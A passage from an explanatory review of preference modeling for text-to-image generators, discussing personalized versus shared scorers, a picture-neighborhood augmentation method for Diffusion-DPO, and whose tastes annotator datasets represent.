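| Q-Align, a general quality scorer | 922 |

Pictures tailored to the viewer would win about 57% of comparisons with unoptimized pictures and 54% with pictures tailored to someone else. Slightly more than half of the improvement came from matching the individual, and the rest from changes that people liked in general. Pictures optimized for HPSv3 would win only 42% of comparisons with unoptimized ones. The search had over-optimized by finding prompts that HPSv3 scored too highly, even though the generator's weights did not change. Six people are too few to show how large the benefit would be for the public.

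### Neighborhoods of pictures

*Seeing Through Preferences* (Bansal, Srivastava and Karande, November 2026) starts from 7,459 human-labeled pairs and builds a "local preference neighborhood" around each preferred picture. These neighborhoods are groups of pictures, not groups of people with similar tastes. The method makes 100 altered copies of each preferred picture with combinations of noise, blur, colour changes, warping and other damage. It discards copies whose ImageReward and aesthetics scores are too close to the original's, then chooses a varied subset of the rest. Each chosen copy becomes a rejected output, with the original picture as the preferred one.

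Three annotators ranked pictures from SDXL and from two versions of it trained with Diffusion-DPO, one on the human pairs and the other on the expanded set. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, they ranked the picture from the model trained on the expanded set first 60% of the time, compared with about 20% for each of the other two models. On PartiPrompts, they ranked it first 69% of the time.

This is a large gain over ordinary Diffusion-DPO, but it isn't evidence about differences in taste. Nearly everyone prefers a clean picture to a warped or pixelated copy, so the added pairs teach qualities that people agree on. They could even make a minority's taste harder to learn, because comparisons with an obvious answer now outnumber the human choices. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that preferences vary between people and suggest personalized neighborhoods as future work.

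### Whose choices count

The datasets behind the common scoring models contain little information about the people who made the choices. HPDv2's 57 annotators account for about 14,000 comparisons each, so one person's quirks can have a large effect on the data. Pick-a-Pic identifies its users but wasn't designed for studying individuals. Maerten and colleagues list several large preference datasets for generated images, but none combines labels for individual users with information such as age or nationality, so it is hard to check whose tastes are missing.

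Taste in images may vary with age. When Maerten and colleagues steered pictures toward the predicted taste of younger people, the colours became more saturated. They conclude that shared scoring models reward saturation because it reflects the taste of dominant groups of annotators, not a universal standard. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. It relies on their own predictor's estimates of what each age group likes, and they don't have the ages of the annotators whose preferences were used to train HPSv3.

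Personalization also misses people who make few choices. Bai and colleagues' 631 users are about one in seven of the people in Pick-a-Pic's training data, and each had made at least 61 choices. Someone who tries a generator twice and leaves because the pictures all look wrong contributes almost nothing to either a shared or a personal model.
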